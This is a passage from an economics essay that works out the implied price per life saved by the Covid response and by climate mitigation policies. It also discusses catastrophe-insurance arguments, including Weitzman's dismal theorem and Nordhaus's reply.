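| Whole response, Yakusheva and colleagues, high | 4% | 1,711,000 | $0.7 million |
| Whole response, Yakusheva and colleagues, low | 4% | 866,000 | $1.3 million |
| Whole response, forecast of 0.81% minus the 0.3% who died | 4% | 1,683,000 | $0.7 million |
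| Whole response, forecast of 0.44% minus the 0.3% who died | 4% | 462,000 | $2.4 million |
| Legal orders only, Herby and colleagues, high | 0.47% | 16,000 | $8.2 million |
| Legal orders only, Herby and colleagues, low | 0.47% | 4,000 | $33 million |

Jones's benchmark lands near the middle of the prices for the whole response, but this is partly luck. It would be accurate if the precautions had prevented about as many deaths as occurred. The table's two forecasts of the death rate without precautions are the ones Hall and colleagues used. Lives saved are estimated by subtracting the actual death rate from a forecast, and when the two rates are nearly equal, a small error in either has a large effect on the result. Jones rounds the American death rate to 0.3 per cent, but 1.3 million deaths among 330 million people is 0.39 per cent. Subtracting that from the 0.44 per cent forecast leaves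 only about 150,000 lives saved, which triples the price to about $7 million per life saved.

The 4 per cent is also the loss in a single year, while the 1.3 million deaths occurred over several years, during which people kept taking some precautions. Counting the later costs would raise the price. A smaller correction would lower it, because $85,000 is a recent figure. American output per person was about $64,000 in 2020, which would reduce Jones's $1.1 million to about $850,000 in 2020 dollars.

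The mismatch in dates is worse for the orders. Herby and colleagues estimated the deaths prevented by the middle of 2020, while the cost covers the full year, so the true price was probably lower than $8.2 million to $33 million. Counting lost schooling would raise it. In the four studies that Herby and colleagues averaged, school closures reduced Covid deaths by about 5.9 per cent, or roughly 8,000 American lives that spring. At $14.1 million each, those lives are worth $113 billion, or about $2,000 per schoolchild. Counting nothing else, the closures were therefore worth their cost only if they reduced the average child's lifetime earnings by less than about $2,000, which is a small fraction of 1 per cent for most people.

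Dividing a cost from one row by the lives saved in another gives a misleading price per life. Dividing the whole $1.12 trillion by the 4,000 to 16,000 lives gives between $70 million and $280 million per life, which would make lockdowns extremely poor value. That figure is too high because it counts spending that frightened people chose to cut as a cost of lockdowns. Dividing the $131 billion by the 1.7 million lives saved by everyone's precautions makes the opposite mistake and gives about $77,000 per life, which is far too low.

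If Gupta and colleagues are right that policy caused 60 per cent of the economic loss, and it saved 16,000 lives, the price would be $42 million per life saved. But orders that kept so many people away from work must also have prevented many contacts between them, so they probably saved more lives than that.

The implied price per life saved by the whole response is well below the value of a statistical life on nearly any assumption, while the price for government orders alone may be above or below it. Most of the sacrifice behind Jones's 4 per cent was voluntary, much like the choices of workers in the wage studies, so it is weaker evidence of what a government was prepared to impose.

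### What people would have paid, and the ages of the dead

Hall and colleagues approached the question from the other side, starting from the consumption people would give up to avoid all the deaths. To a first approximation,

share of consumption = death rate × value of a life-year × years of life each victim loses

with the life-year valued in multiples of annual consumption. They valued it at 6 times consumption, or $270,000, which corresponds to a VSL of $10.8 million, and estimated that the average victim would have lived another 14.5 years. A death rate of 0.44 per cent then gives 0.0044 × 6 × 14.5, or about 38 per cent of a year's consumption.

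That is too high, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Giving up a holiday is easier than giving up meals. Under Hall and colleagues' assumption about how quickly the harm grows, the corrected answer is the first answer divided by one plus itself. So 0.38 becomes 0.38 ÷ 1.38, or 28 per cent. For the death rate of 0.81 per cent, the correction lowers the answer from 70 per cent to 41 per cent.

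Jones later described the 28 per cent as a share of GDP, but the original calculation refers to consumption, which was about $45,000 per person. People would thus have paid at most about $12,600 each for complete protection, which is closer to 19 per cent of output, or nearly $3 million for each life saved. No policy offered complete protection, so it doesn't follow that spending 4 per cent on partial protection was too little.

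This result depends heavily on how many years of life each victim is assumed to have lost. Hall and colleagues used 14.5 years, which gives 28 per cent of consumption. If they had counted every victim at the full VSL, as though each had 40 years left, the formula would give 51 per cent. Yakusheva and colleagues assume a loss of 5.64 quality-adjusted life-years per victim. A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life marked down for poor health, and many of the dead were already ill. With 5.64 years, the formula gives 13 per cent.

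Existing illness explains only part of that gap, and perhaps not much of it. Hall and colleagues checked a study of victims' existing diseases and found that accounting for them reduced the victims' expected remaining life only from about 14 years to 13. They also found that people under 65 accounted for 23 of the 41 percentage points in their higher estimate, even though the median victim was about 75. A 50-year-old was far less likely to die of Covid than an 80-year-old but had far more years to lose. So even someone who counts in life-years would be wrong to treat the pandemic as a danger only to people at the very end of their lives.

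Other economists valued the American lives at stake at between $7.9 trillion and $65 trillion, compared with $6.1 trillion for Hall and colleagues. Linda Thunström and colleagues reached $12.4 trillion by valuing 1.24 million lives at $10 million each, regardless of age. Luigi Zingales reached $65 trillion by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 years of life lost per death, which is about what people in their thirties would lose. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam used life-years and reached $7.9 trillion, more than Hall and colleagues mainly because they did not account for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last.

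The choice also determines whether the orders pass a cost-benefit test. At the health department's $611,000 per life-year, with future years discounted at 3 per cent, a victim with 14.5 years left is valued at about $7.1 million, and one with 5.64 years left at about $3.1 million. At their most favourable price, $8.2 million per life, the orders pass if each life is valued at the VSL of $14.1 million but fail at either of the lower values. The whole response passes at all three values, whichever of its prices in the table is used.

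### Two cost-benefit studies that disagree

To avoid putting a money value on life, Yakusheva and colleagues compared the deaths caused by the downturn with the deaths prevented by the response. They used earlier research suggesting one extra death for every $9.1 million to $38.5 million of lost income. They put the loss of American output in the first half of 2020 at $2.23 trillion and concluded that the downturn would kill between 57,922 and 245,055 people, far fewer than the response saved. The result was unclear in life-years. They assumed that each person killed by the downturn would lose 36.1 healthy years, over six times as many as a Covid victim. On that assumption, the downturn would take 2.1 to 8.9 million life-years, while the response saved 4.9 to 9.7 million.

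The $2.23 trillion figure looks far too large. It is more than a tenth of a year's American output, and more than twice the loss of roughly 4 per cent that Jones gives. It may come from adding two quarterly changes in output, which official US statistics express at annual rates. That would overstate the loss about fourfold. A 4 per cent loss was about $0.86 trillion at the time. With that figure, the downturn would lose between 0.8 and 3.4 million life-years, and the response would have a net benefit on both measures. But the estimate of lives saved is probably also too high, for the reasons already given, so the correction doesn't settle whether the response had a net benefit.

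Yanovskiy and Socol (2022), in *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?*, came to the opposite conclusion, estimating that lockdowns may destroy 20 times as many life-years as they save. They put the cost of a year of lockdowns in Israel at $30 billion, and assumed that a prudent government would spend at most 150 per cent of GDP per person, or $67,500, to gain one healthy year of life. Dividing the first figure by the second and rounding up, they got 500,000 lost life-years, which they equated with about 100,000 Covid deaths. To estimate the lives saved, they used a review of 130 countries which suggested that early closures had prevented 1.5 deaths per million people per day. Over a year, that would have saved about 5,000 Israelis, a twentieth of the 100,000 deaths.

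The division by $67,500 is the weak step, because that figure is a limit on what a health system should pay for a year of life, not a measure of how many years people lose when they become poorer. Using the research that Yakusheva and colleagues relied on, a loss of $30 billion would cause between 800 and 3,300 deaths, fewer than the 5,000 lives that the lockdowns saved. At 36.1 years each, those deaths would amount to between 28,000 and 119,000 life-years, while the 5,000 people saved would gain about 25,000, at five years each. The lockdowns would still have led to more years of life lost than saved, but the ratio would be between slightly more than one and about five.

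By their figures, spending $30 billion to save 5,000 people costs $6 million per life, less than half the US value of a statistical life. That is $1.2 million per year of life gained, about twice what the US health department would pay.

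## Climate mitigation: growth given up, price per tonne and price per life

The American economy lost output to Covid within a year, and statisticians measured the loss as it happened. The costs of climate policy build up over decades, and most published figures estimate how much growth the world would have to give up for a safer climate under policies that no government has fully carried out. The prices countries already charge for emissions show how much growth the world has been willing to give up.

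### What ambitious mitigation would cost

The standard estimates come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* compares world output under strict policies with output if the policies of 2020 continue.

| Warming limit | World output in 2050 | Annual growth, 2020 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
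| 2°C | 1.3 to 2.7 per cent lower | 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points lower |
| 1.5°C | 2.6 to 4.2 per cent lower | 0.09 to 0.14 percentage points lower |

In all these models the world economy at least doubles by 2050, which requires growth of about 2.3 per cent a year. At that rate, the world would reach its 2050 income about 7 to 14 months late under the 2°C limit and 14 to 22 months late under the 1.5°C limit.

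Each range covers the middle half of the modelled pathways, so a quarter of them cost more than the upper figure. The 2°C pathways assume that all countries act together from 2025 at the latest, which they have not done. Most importantly, the estimates leave out the damage that mitigation avoids, such as failed harvests and flooded cities. The IPCC found that in models that include this damage, limiting warming to 2°C is worth its cost unless the damage is near the low end of its estimated range or the discount rate is high. It thought the evidence was too limited to conclude the same about 1.5°C.

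Newer official estimates differ on whether mitigation lowers output at all, even before counting avoided damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, modelled policies that would hold warming to about 1.7°C. Its *Accelerated climate action can deliver strong economic benefits* (2025) projects that world output in 2040 would be 0.21 per cent higher than under current policies. Higher fuel prices and other constraints lower output by 0.87 per cent, but better energy efficiency adds 0.34 per cent, lower labour taxes and payments to households add 0.09, and extra investment adds 0.66.

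Without the investment, output would be about 0.4 per cent lower, so whether the policies look like a cost or a gain depends on the investment. The OECD assumes that money spent on wind farms and power lines doesn't displace other productive investment. That is plausible in a slump, when workers and savings are idle, but much less so over 15 years.

The NGFS, a network of central banks, used a model built by the International Monetary Fund to calculate the carbon prices that would meet national pledges for 2035 (*The macroeconomic effects and monetary policy implications of climate mitigation policies*, 2026). The euro area would need $240 a tonne and China only $30, because China's existing trend already brings it close to its pledge. In the model, output falls over the following decade in every region that acts, and falls most in oil-exporting countries. Energy becomes more expensive, which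 makes machines and buildings less profitable, and green investment doesn't fully replace the investment that firms cancel.

The NGFS model probably overstates this loss, because it omits cheap battery storage and the fall in clean technology prices as more people adopt it. But the pledges are modest. They would cut emissions to 12 per cent below their 2019 level by 2035, while a 2°C path requires a cut of 35 per cent.

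Guillemette (2025), in *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, estimates when mitigation would leave world output higher than under business as usual. If warming does severe damage, this happens in the mid-2040s if mitigation costs fall quickly and in the mid-2050s if they fall slowly. If the damage is middling, it happens around 2085 if costs fall quickly and not before 2100 if they fall slowly. The OECD's *Investing in Climate for Growth and Development* (2025) is more optimistic, with gains of up to 3 per cent of output by 2050 and 13 per cent by 2100. Whether strict mitigation lowers growth over this century therefore depends on how much damage warming does, and estimates of that damage vary widely. Guillemette puts the loss of output in 2100 at nearly 9 per cent on a median damage curve and 36 per cent on a high one.

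### What existing carbon prices have done to output

A government can price carbon by taxing each tonne of emissions, or by capping total emissions and requiring firms to hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Europe has used both methods long enough for economists to look for effects on growth.

Metcalf and Stock (2023), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Europe's Carbon Taxes*, compared European countries that introduced carbon taxes at different times and rates. Their estimates of the effect on growth in output and employment ranged from zero to slightly positive, with no robust evidence of a loss. Känzig (2023), in *The Unequal Economic Consequences of Carbon Pricing*, studied the European Union's permit market. He looked at how the permit price jumped when regulators announced changes to supply, and tracked the economy afterwards. Energy prices rose, emissions and economic activity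 fell, and poorer households bore more of the loss.

The two results can be partly reconciled. In *Climate Policy and the Economy* (2023), Känzig and Konradt also found that the permit market had cost more than the taxes. They attributed the difference partly to several countries using carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes. Känzig's method also measures the effect of surprises, whereas firms usually know about a tax in advance and can prepare for it.

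Neither study gives a reliable total for the output Europe has lost, but the sums involved are small. Governments worldwide collected $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, and Europe and Central Asia accounted for more than 85 per cent of it, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. That share is less than half a per cent of the region's output. Because the price of a tonne is observable, it is easier to start there and ask how many tonnes cause one death.

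### How many tonnes cause one death

Economists usually express the harm from emissions as a social cost of carbon, the monetary value of all the damage from one extra tonne. In principle, this is also the right level for a carbon tax. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, report that the estimates in economist Richard Tol's database of 147 studies have a median of $103 a tonne and a mean of $165. The estimate in another review is $132.

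The official American carbon value has changed with elections. EPA adopted a central figure of $190 a tonne in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that maintained government-wide estimates, and in May OMB told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it. American regulators therefore had no carbon value in general use at the start of 2026.

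A social cost of carbon combines deaths with lost harvests and damaged buildings, and it depends on the discount rate and the value given to a life. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) proposed a simpler measure, the number of people one extra tonne kills. He started from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which the economy produces emissions that raise the temperature, and a higher temperature reduces output. In the 2016 version of DICE, deaths make up less than 5 per cent of the damage.

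Bressler surveyed 100 studies of climate and mortality, looking for worldwide projections that allowed for adaptation, such as more air conditioning. He used the three that came closest to fit a curve that gives the percentage rise in the death rate at each level of warming. He then added one tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 and calculated

deaths per tonne = sum over the years 2020 to 2100 of (extra warming × slope of the mortality curve × deaths that year without climate change)

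The estimate is large because the curve steepens as temperatures rise. At 2°C of warming it gives about 100,000 extra deaths a year worldwide, and at 4°C more than four million. A tonne emitted in 2020 stays in the air for centuries, so it still adds a little warmth in the 2090s, when in this scenario each bit of warmth kills many more people. Of the 226 deaths caused by a million tonnes, five occur between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100. Bressler's unrounded figure is 4,434 tonnes per death, about what 3.5 Americans emit in their lifetimes.

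The range around this estimate is very wide, from 678 deaths per million tonnes, or one for every 1,475 tonnes, to 171 lives saved. The low end is possible because milder winters could prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause. If it were right, cutting emissions would increase deaths, so a carbon price could not be converted into a price per life saved. But Bressler counts only deaths from temperature and leaves out those from disease, war, hunger and floods, so his central estimate is probably too low.

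The result also depends on what everyone else emits. The figure of 4,434 tonnes per death assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100. On a low-emission path that ends at 2.4°C, extra warming causes fewer deaths, so it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause one. Bressler calls this the optimal path and says it results from full decarbonisation by 2050. But in the OECD's modelling, current policies already lead to 2.4°C, and Guillemette's business-as-usual scenario reaches 2.5°C. If those projections are right, 9,318 tonnes is now the better central figure, and every price per life based on 4,434 should roughly double.

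Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, suggest one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This newer estimate is close to Bressler's original one but rests on much less evidence. It is a rule of thumb based on the assumption that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon would eventually kill about a billion people, so its agreement with Bressler adds little support to either estimate.

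When Bressler included deaths from climate change in the DICE model, valuing each year of life at four times average world consumption, the social cost of carbon rose from $37 to $258 a tonne, with a range of −$69 to $545. On the low-emission path, the central estimate is $158. Valuing a life-year at twice consumption lowers the $258 to $177, and using eight times raises it to $414. Hall and colleagues used six times consumption in their work on Covid.

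Bressler values lives equally wherever people live, which matters even more. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group whose 2019 report was one of his three sources, counted life-years, gave them a lower value in poorer regions, and valued the deaths from a tonne of emissions at only $38. When it valued all lives equally, the figure rose to $149.

### The price per life

The conversion takes one multiplication:

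price per life = price per tonne × tonnes per death

The average carbon price is nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). At 4,434 tonnes per life, that is about $93,000 per life, less than a hundredth of the American value of a statistical life ($14.1 million).

Climate Focus' *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* describes the previous year's figure, $19, as an average "for implemented instruments", so it leaves out emissions that nobody prices. Carbon prices apply to just over 29 per cent of the world's emissions. Averaged over all emissions, the $21 price falls to about $6 per tonne, and the price per life falls to about $27,000.

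A rough check supports the $21 average. Ritchie and Rosado find that about 5 per cent of world emissions are priced at $65 to $90 a tonne, mostly in Western Europe, and less than 0.5 per cent at more than $100. Prices in most other carbon markets are under $10. If the average price on the remaining priced emissions is about $7, the tonne-weighted average across all priced emissions is about $21.

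The average price also overstates what firms pay, for which government revenue is a better guide. Charging $21 a tonne on about 17 billion tonnes would raise roughly $360 billion a year, more than three times what governments collected. One reason for the gap is that governments give many permits away, and the coverage figures in the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing Dashboard* don't always allow for this. A free permit still encourages a firm to cut emissions, because the firm can sell any permit it doesn't need, so the price is a better guide than revenue to how strongly the policy discourages the next tonne.

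The dashboard leaves out taxes on petrol and diesel, which also discourage emissions, although governments usually introduced them to raise money. It also leaves out support for fossil fuels, which encourages emissions. That support exceeded $1 trillion in 2023, according to the OECD, or about $17 per tonne of global emissions. Subtracting it from the $6 would make the global carbon price negative, before adding back fuel taxes. A single world price per life therefore depends heavily on which policies are counted, and the price in a region with a serious policy is more informative.

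Europe and Central Asia has the highest regional average price, $68 a tonne, which works out to about $300,000 per life, or $630,000 with the low-emission figure. The table compares these prices with the $240 the euro area would need to meet its pledge and with Bressler's estimates of the full damage.

| Price of a tonne | Per life at 4,434 tonnes | Per life at 9,318 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $6, world average over all emissions | $27,000 | $57,000 |
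| $21, world average where a price exists | $93,000 | $196,000 |
| $68, Europe and Central Asia | $300,000 | $630,000 |
| $240, euro area pledge for 2035 (NGFS) | $1.06 million | $2.2 million |
| $258, social cost with 4.1°C of warming (Bressler) | $1.14 million | – |
| $158, social cost with 2.4°C of warming (Bressler) | – | $1.47 million |

The prices in the last three rows are far above what most governments charge, although Norway and Uruguay charge more than $158 a tonne on some of their emissions, according to Ritchie and Rosado. The pledge resembles a stated preference, and at $240 a tonne it implies a price per life more than three times the one at Europe's current carbon price. The two social costs are Bressler's model's estimates of the damage from emissions. They include damage other than deaths, and deaths up to 2510, while the tonnes-per-death figure counts only deaths before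 2100. The price per life calculated from these figures therefore overstates the value the model gives to a life.

The IPCC's cost estimates also imply a rough price. If world output doubles from about $100 trillion to $200 trillion by 2050, a 2 per cent loss is $4 trillion in that year. Suppose the policy avoids 40 billion tonnes of emissions that year (the world emitted 59 billion in 2019). The average cost would then be $100 a tonne, or about $930,000 per life on the low-emission path. The true price for deaths this century would be higher, because a tonne emitted in 2050 has less time to do harm before 2100 than one emitted in 2020. Ambitious mitigation therefore looks several times more expensive per life than the policies countries have adopted, but still much cheaper than the American VSL.

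We can't conclude that Europeans value a life at $300,000, because that price is only a lower bound and they may value it far more highly. Also, the European permit market opened in 2005, 16 years before Bressler's estimate, so its designers can't have weighed the price against his deaths per tonne.

Where there is no carbon price, the same logic gives an upper bound on what a government will pay to save a life. The IPCC estimated that measures costing less than $20 a tonne could cut world emissions in 2030 by more than a quarter of their 2019 level. A government that knows about such a measure and turns it down is refusing to save a life for less than $89,000. That inference is fair only if the government knew how many deaths were at stake and had the administrative capacity to act, and many governments had neither.

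### Corrections to the price

A carbon price is a marginal cost, meaning the cost of the last tonne cut. A firm charged $21 a tonne will make every cut that costs less than that and pay the charge on its remaining emissions. Its cuts may range in cost from almost nothing to nearly $21 a tonne. If costs rise steadily across that range, the average is about $10.50, or $47,000 per life. The charge on the remaining emissions isn't lost output, because the government receives the money and can use it to lower other taxes. The average is therefore the better estimate of growth forgone, while the marginal price better indicates how much a government was willing to make firms spend to cut a tonne.

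Most climate policy consists of subsidies and standards, which usually cost more per tonne than a carbon tax. A tax lets each firm and household choose its cheapest cut, while a solar subsidy pays for panels even where insulation would be cheaper. *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Gillingham and Stock, 2018) collected estimates of $48 to $310 a tonne for American fuel-economy standards and $140 to $2,100 for solar subsidies. At 4,434 tonnes per death, the standards cost between $210,000 and $1.4 million per life, and the subsidies between $620,000 and $9.3 million. A country with a low carbon price may therefore be paying a lot per life through other policies. But early subsidies also helped make solar power cheap for later buyers, and Gillingham and Stock warn that estimates like these leave that benefit out. Counting the tonnes that cheap panels now avoid in India could change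 the price per life of the first German panels from very high to very low.

The price per life is higher if deaths further in the future are given less weight. Bressler's figures for mid-century and the 2090s imply that the average death comes about 60 years after the emission. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a death 60 years away counts as 0.17 of a death today, which raises the price from $93,000 to about $550,000. At 7 per cent, it rises to $5.4 million. The increase is smaller if people become richer and will pay more for safety, as the US health department assumes when it raises its value of a statistical life with earnings. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the price is about $170,000.

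Most of the deaths also happen abroad. The European Union has about one-eighteenth of the world's people. If climate deaths fell evenly across the world, a European government that counted only its own citizens would be paying 18 times $300,000, or $5.4 million, per life saved. Discounting those deaths at 3 per cent raises this to about $32 million, more than twice the American VSL. The true figure is probably higher, since hot countries suffer most from further warming. So a government that counted only European lives would not pay $68 a tonne to save them, at least on these assumptions. European governments may also care about people elsewhere, or hope that their cuts will persuade other countries to make theirs. American agencies faced the same choice about whether to count people abroad under the different versions of Circular A-4, and for climate change that choice matters more than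 almost any other assumption.

The last correction lowers the price per life, because mitigation has benefits besides saving lives, and their value should be subtracted from the cost. The damage from a tonne of emissions in DICE was $37 before Bressler added deaths from warming, and almost all of that is lost output. Subtracting $37 from Europe's $68 leaves $31, or about $137,000 per life. The world average of $21 is less than $37, so on these figures the cuts would pay for themselves even if warming killed nobody.

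Even that omits the protection against extreme warming and the benefits of cleaner air. A power station that burns less coal emits less soot, and the people who live longer as a result are mostly its neighbours, who benefit within a few years. If a government closes the station for their sake, the benefits at home may exceed the cost, and its carbon price is then weak evidence of what it would pay to protect strangers at the end of the century.

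## Climate mitigation as insurance against the worst outcomes

An expected death counts the same whether it comes from ordinary heatwaves or from a small chance of a global disaster, but people may be willing to pay extra to avoid the disaster. Households pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because losing the house would hurt far more than paying the premium. Mitigation can be seen as a premium that the world pays to lower the chance of extreme warming. The useful measure is then the cost of lowering that chance by one percentage point, and how much a point is worth depends on how bad the disaster would be.

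Economists describe the household's attitude to risk with a number called relative risk aversion. At a value of 2, a common choice, they measure welfare as minus one divided by consumption. Starting from a consumption of 1, losing a quarter lowers welfare by a third of a unit, losing half lowers it by 1, and losing 99 per cent lowers it by 99. A 1 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of consumption is therefore about as bad as losing half for certain.

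### Weitzman's argument

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that insurance against extreme warming could be worth almost any sum. He began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the IPCC thought it was probably between 2 and 4.5°C, but couldn't exclude much higher values. Weitzman averaged the results of 22 studies the IPCC had cited and got a 5 per cent chance that it was above 7°C and a 1 per cent chance that it was above 10°C.

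He then allowed for thawing soils, which release more greenhouse gas as they warm. Sensitivity equals 1.2 ÷ (1 − g), where g is the combined strength of all such feedbacks, so a small addition to g raises sensitivity most when g is close to 1. Adding 0.067 for the soils raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but raises 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman settled on a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures crude guesses without a basis in hard science.

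His next premise was that the probabilities have a fat tail, meaning that extreme events become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Earthquakes have a fat tail, unlike people's heights, which have a thin one. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* points out that the Japanese earthquake of 2011 was six times larger than any measured there before, and that if earthquakes were distributed like heights, it would have been equivalent to a woman 20 feet tall. In one typical fat-tailed distribution, an event twice as large is always one-eighth as likely. In the thin-tailed normal distribution, doubling an event's size from two to four standard deviations above the average makes it about 700 times rarer, and doubling it again to eight makes it another 50 billion times rarer.

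Weitzman thought the tail was fat because nobody knows how widely the outcomes are spread. Even if they follow a normal distribution, scientists have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. The true spread may be larger than their estimate, and averaging over all the possible spreads produces a distribution with a fat tail. More evidence shrinks the tail, but it stays fat because extreme events are rare in the data.

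Finally, Weitzman assumed that the loss of welfare rises steeply as consumption falls. Nobody knows how far consumption would fall in a much hotter world. Most climate models used a damage curve that economists had chosen for convenience. Weitzman preferred a steeper one, but no data can show which is right. If both curves give a loss of 2.5 per cent at 2.5°C, they give nearly the same loss at 5°C. At 20°C the usual curve gives a loss of 62 per cent, and his gives 80 per cent.

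Together, these premises produce what Weitzman called the dismal theorem. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The growth in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the amount people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

Weitzman knew that nobody can pay an infinite sum, so he put a floor under consumption. Its level depends on λ, a kind of VSL for civilisation as a whole, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. At a relative risk aversion of 2, his equations imply that the most a society would pay to remove a probability q of its own end is

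share of consumption = λq ÷ (1 + λq)

This has the same form as Hall and colleagues' correction for Covid. In Weitzman's example, a risk of 0.5 per cent and a λ of 1,000 give 83 per cent of consumption. If λ is 100, roughly what the VSL for individuals implies, the figure falls to 33 per cent. As λ rises, the floor approaches zero and the price of guaranteed future consumption again grows without limit. The value of the insurance therefore depends mainly on λ, which no one can measure.

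Weitzman didn't recommend spending nearly everything on the climate, and he acknowledged that his theorem doesn't determine how much insurance to buy. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built the DICE model, replied that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he suggested testing whether the best policy stops changing as planners consider rarer disasters. A city might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault after considering the worst earthquake in a century, then repeat the analysis for the worst in a thousand years, in ten thousand, and so on. Usually the safe distance stops growing. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy, which is the situation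 Weitzman described.

The expected loss is infinite only if a total collapse of consumption is infinitely bad, which Nordhaus found unrealistic. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in a billion billion, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin. If the loss is enormous but finite, so is the value of the insurance. Weitzman had anticipated this objection and replied that any limit on the loss only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst sets the limit.

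The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough. Nordhaus showed that, in a simplified version, relative risk aversion has to exceed the tail's exponent plus one. An exponent of 3 means that a collapse to half a given level is one-eighth as likely. He estimated the exponent from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and got about 4.2 for all falls in output of more than 15 per cent, but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Taking 3 as a round figure, the theorem requires a risk aversion of at least 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show.

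That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an exponent of 2.4 puts the threshold at 3.4, and economists use values on both sides of it, from 2 to 5 or even higher (Martin and Pindyck 2015, *Averting Catastrophes*). The collapses also came mostly from wars and swings in commodity prices, so they may be a poor guide to a climate that no society has experienced.

Nordhaus also thought that Weitzman had exaggerated the chance of extreme warming. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, which gives an imprecise study as much influence as a precise one. Combining the studies' evidence would narrow the range. Nordhaus also cited 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core, which suggest that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C. The ice core data are probably the better argument, although Weitzman had pointed out that even with a firm limit on warming, the damage at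 high temperatures would remain unknown.

The most important objection for pricing a policy is that the theorem doesn't account for what any policy would achieve. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their fat tail would be irrelevant to what a government should do. An infinite expected loss therefore doesn't justify an infinite payment. As in any other case, the justified payment depends on how much risk it would avert.

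Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. By then his disagreement with Weitzman over the dismal theorem was limited, since both wanted analysts to take improbable disasters seriously. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5 per cent, a range that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes.

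### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman listed about half a dozen other dangers that might rival climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems. Martin and Pindyck showed that a society facing several such dangers may be wrong to avert them all, even if each is worth averting on its own.

In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a later date unless they are averted. A society can avert either one by giving up 35 per cent of its consumption, both now and later. Relative risk aversion is 2, and welfare is the sum of utility now and utility later.

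| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe alone is worth 40 per cent of consumption, more than it costs. Averting both is worth only 60 per cent, not 80, because paying to avert one makes the society poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Averting the other is then worth 33 per cent of what remains, less than the 35 per cent it would cost.

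Dangers that a society leaves in place have the opposite effect. If only one of these catastrophes existed, averting it would be worth 33 per cent, so the society should not pay 35 per cent. If the second also exists and is left in place, it makes the future poorer and protection against the first more valuable, so averting the first is worth 40 per cent.

Martin and Pindyck then applied the method to seven real dangers, using rough estimates of probability, damage and cost. At a risk aversion of 2, averting a climate catastrophe is worth 4.8 per cent of consumption and costs 4 per cent, so it passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But the best plan averts a pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, and leaves out the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At a risk aversion of 4, averting the climate catastrophe is worth 18 per cent of consumption, and the best plan includes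 it but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. How much a society should pay to avert one catastrophe therefore depends on which others it is also paying to avert.

Some of these disasters would mainly kill people, and Martin and Pindyck count the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as an equal percentage fall in consumption. A pandemic that killed 3.5 per cent of people would therefore be at least as bad as losing 17.5 per cent of consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, another of their papers, explains that people who die lose all their welfare, while those who consume a little less lose only a little. The multiple assumes that the value of a statistical life is six times lifetime consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), they estimated that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10 per cent or more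 of annual consumption. Part of that value arises because the separate risk of deep economic contractions makes protection against pandemics more valuable, as the second catastrophe did in their simple example.

### The price of a percentage point

Their climate figures imply that removing one percentage point of risk costs 0.2 per cent of consumption every year. They assumed a 20 per cent chance, within 50 or 60 years, of warming bad enough to cut consumption by a fifth, and that holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million would remove this risk entirely. To estimate what that would cost, they started with estimates of 1 to 3 per cent of GDP for complying with the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, and doubled the middle one to 4 per cent. Dividing this by the 20 percentage points of risk removed gives the 0.2 per cent.

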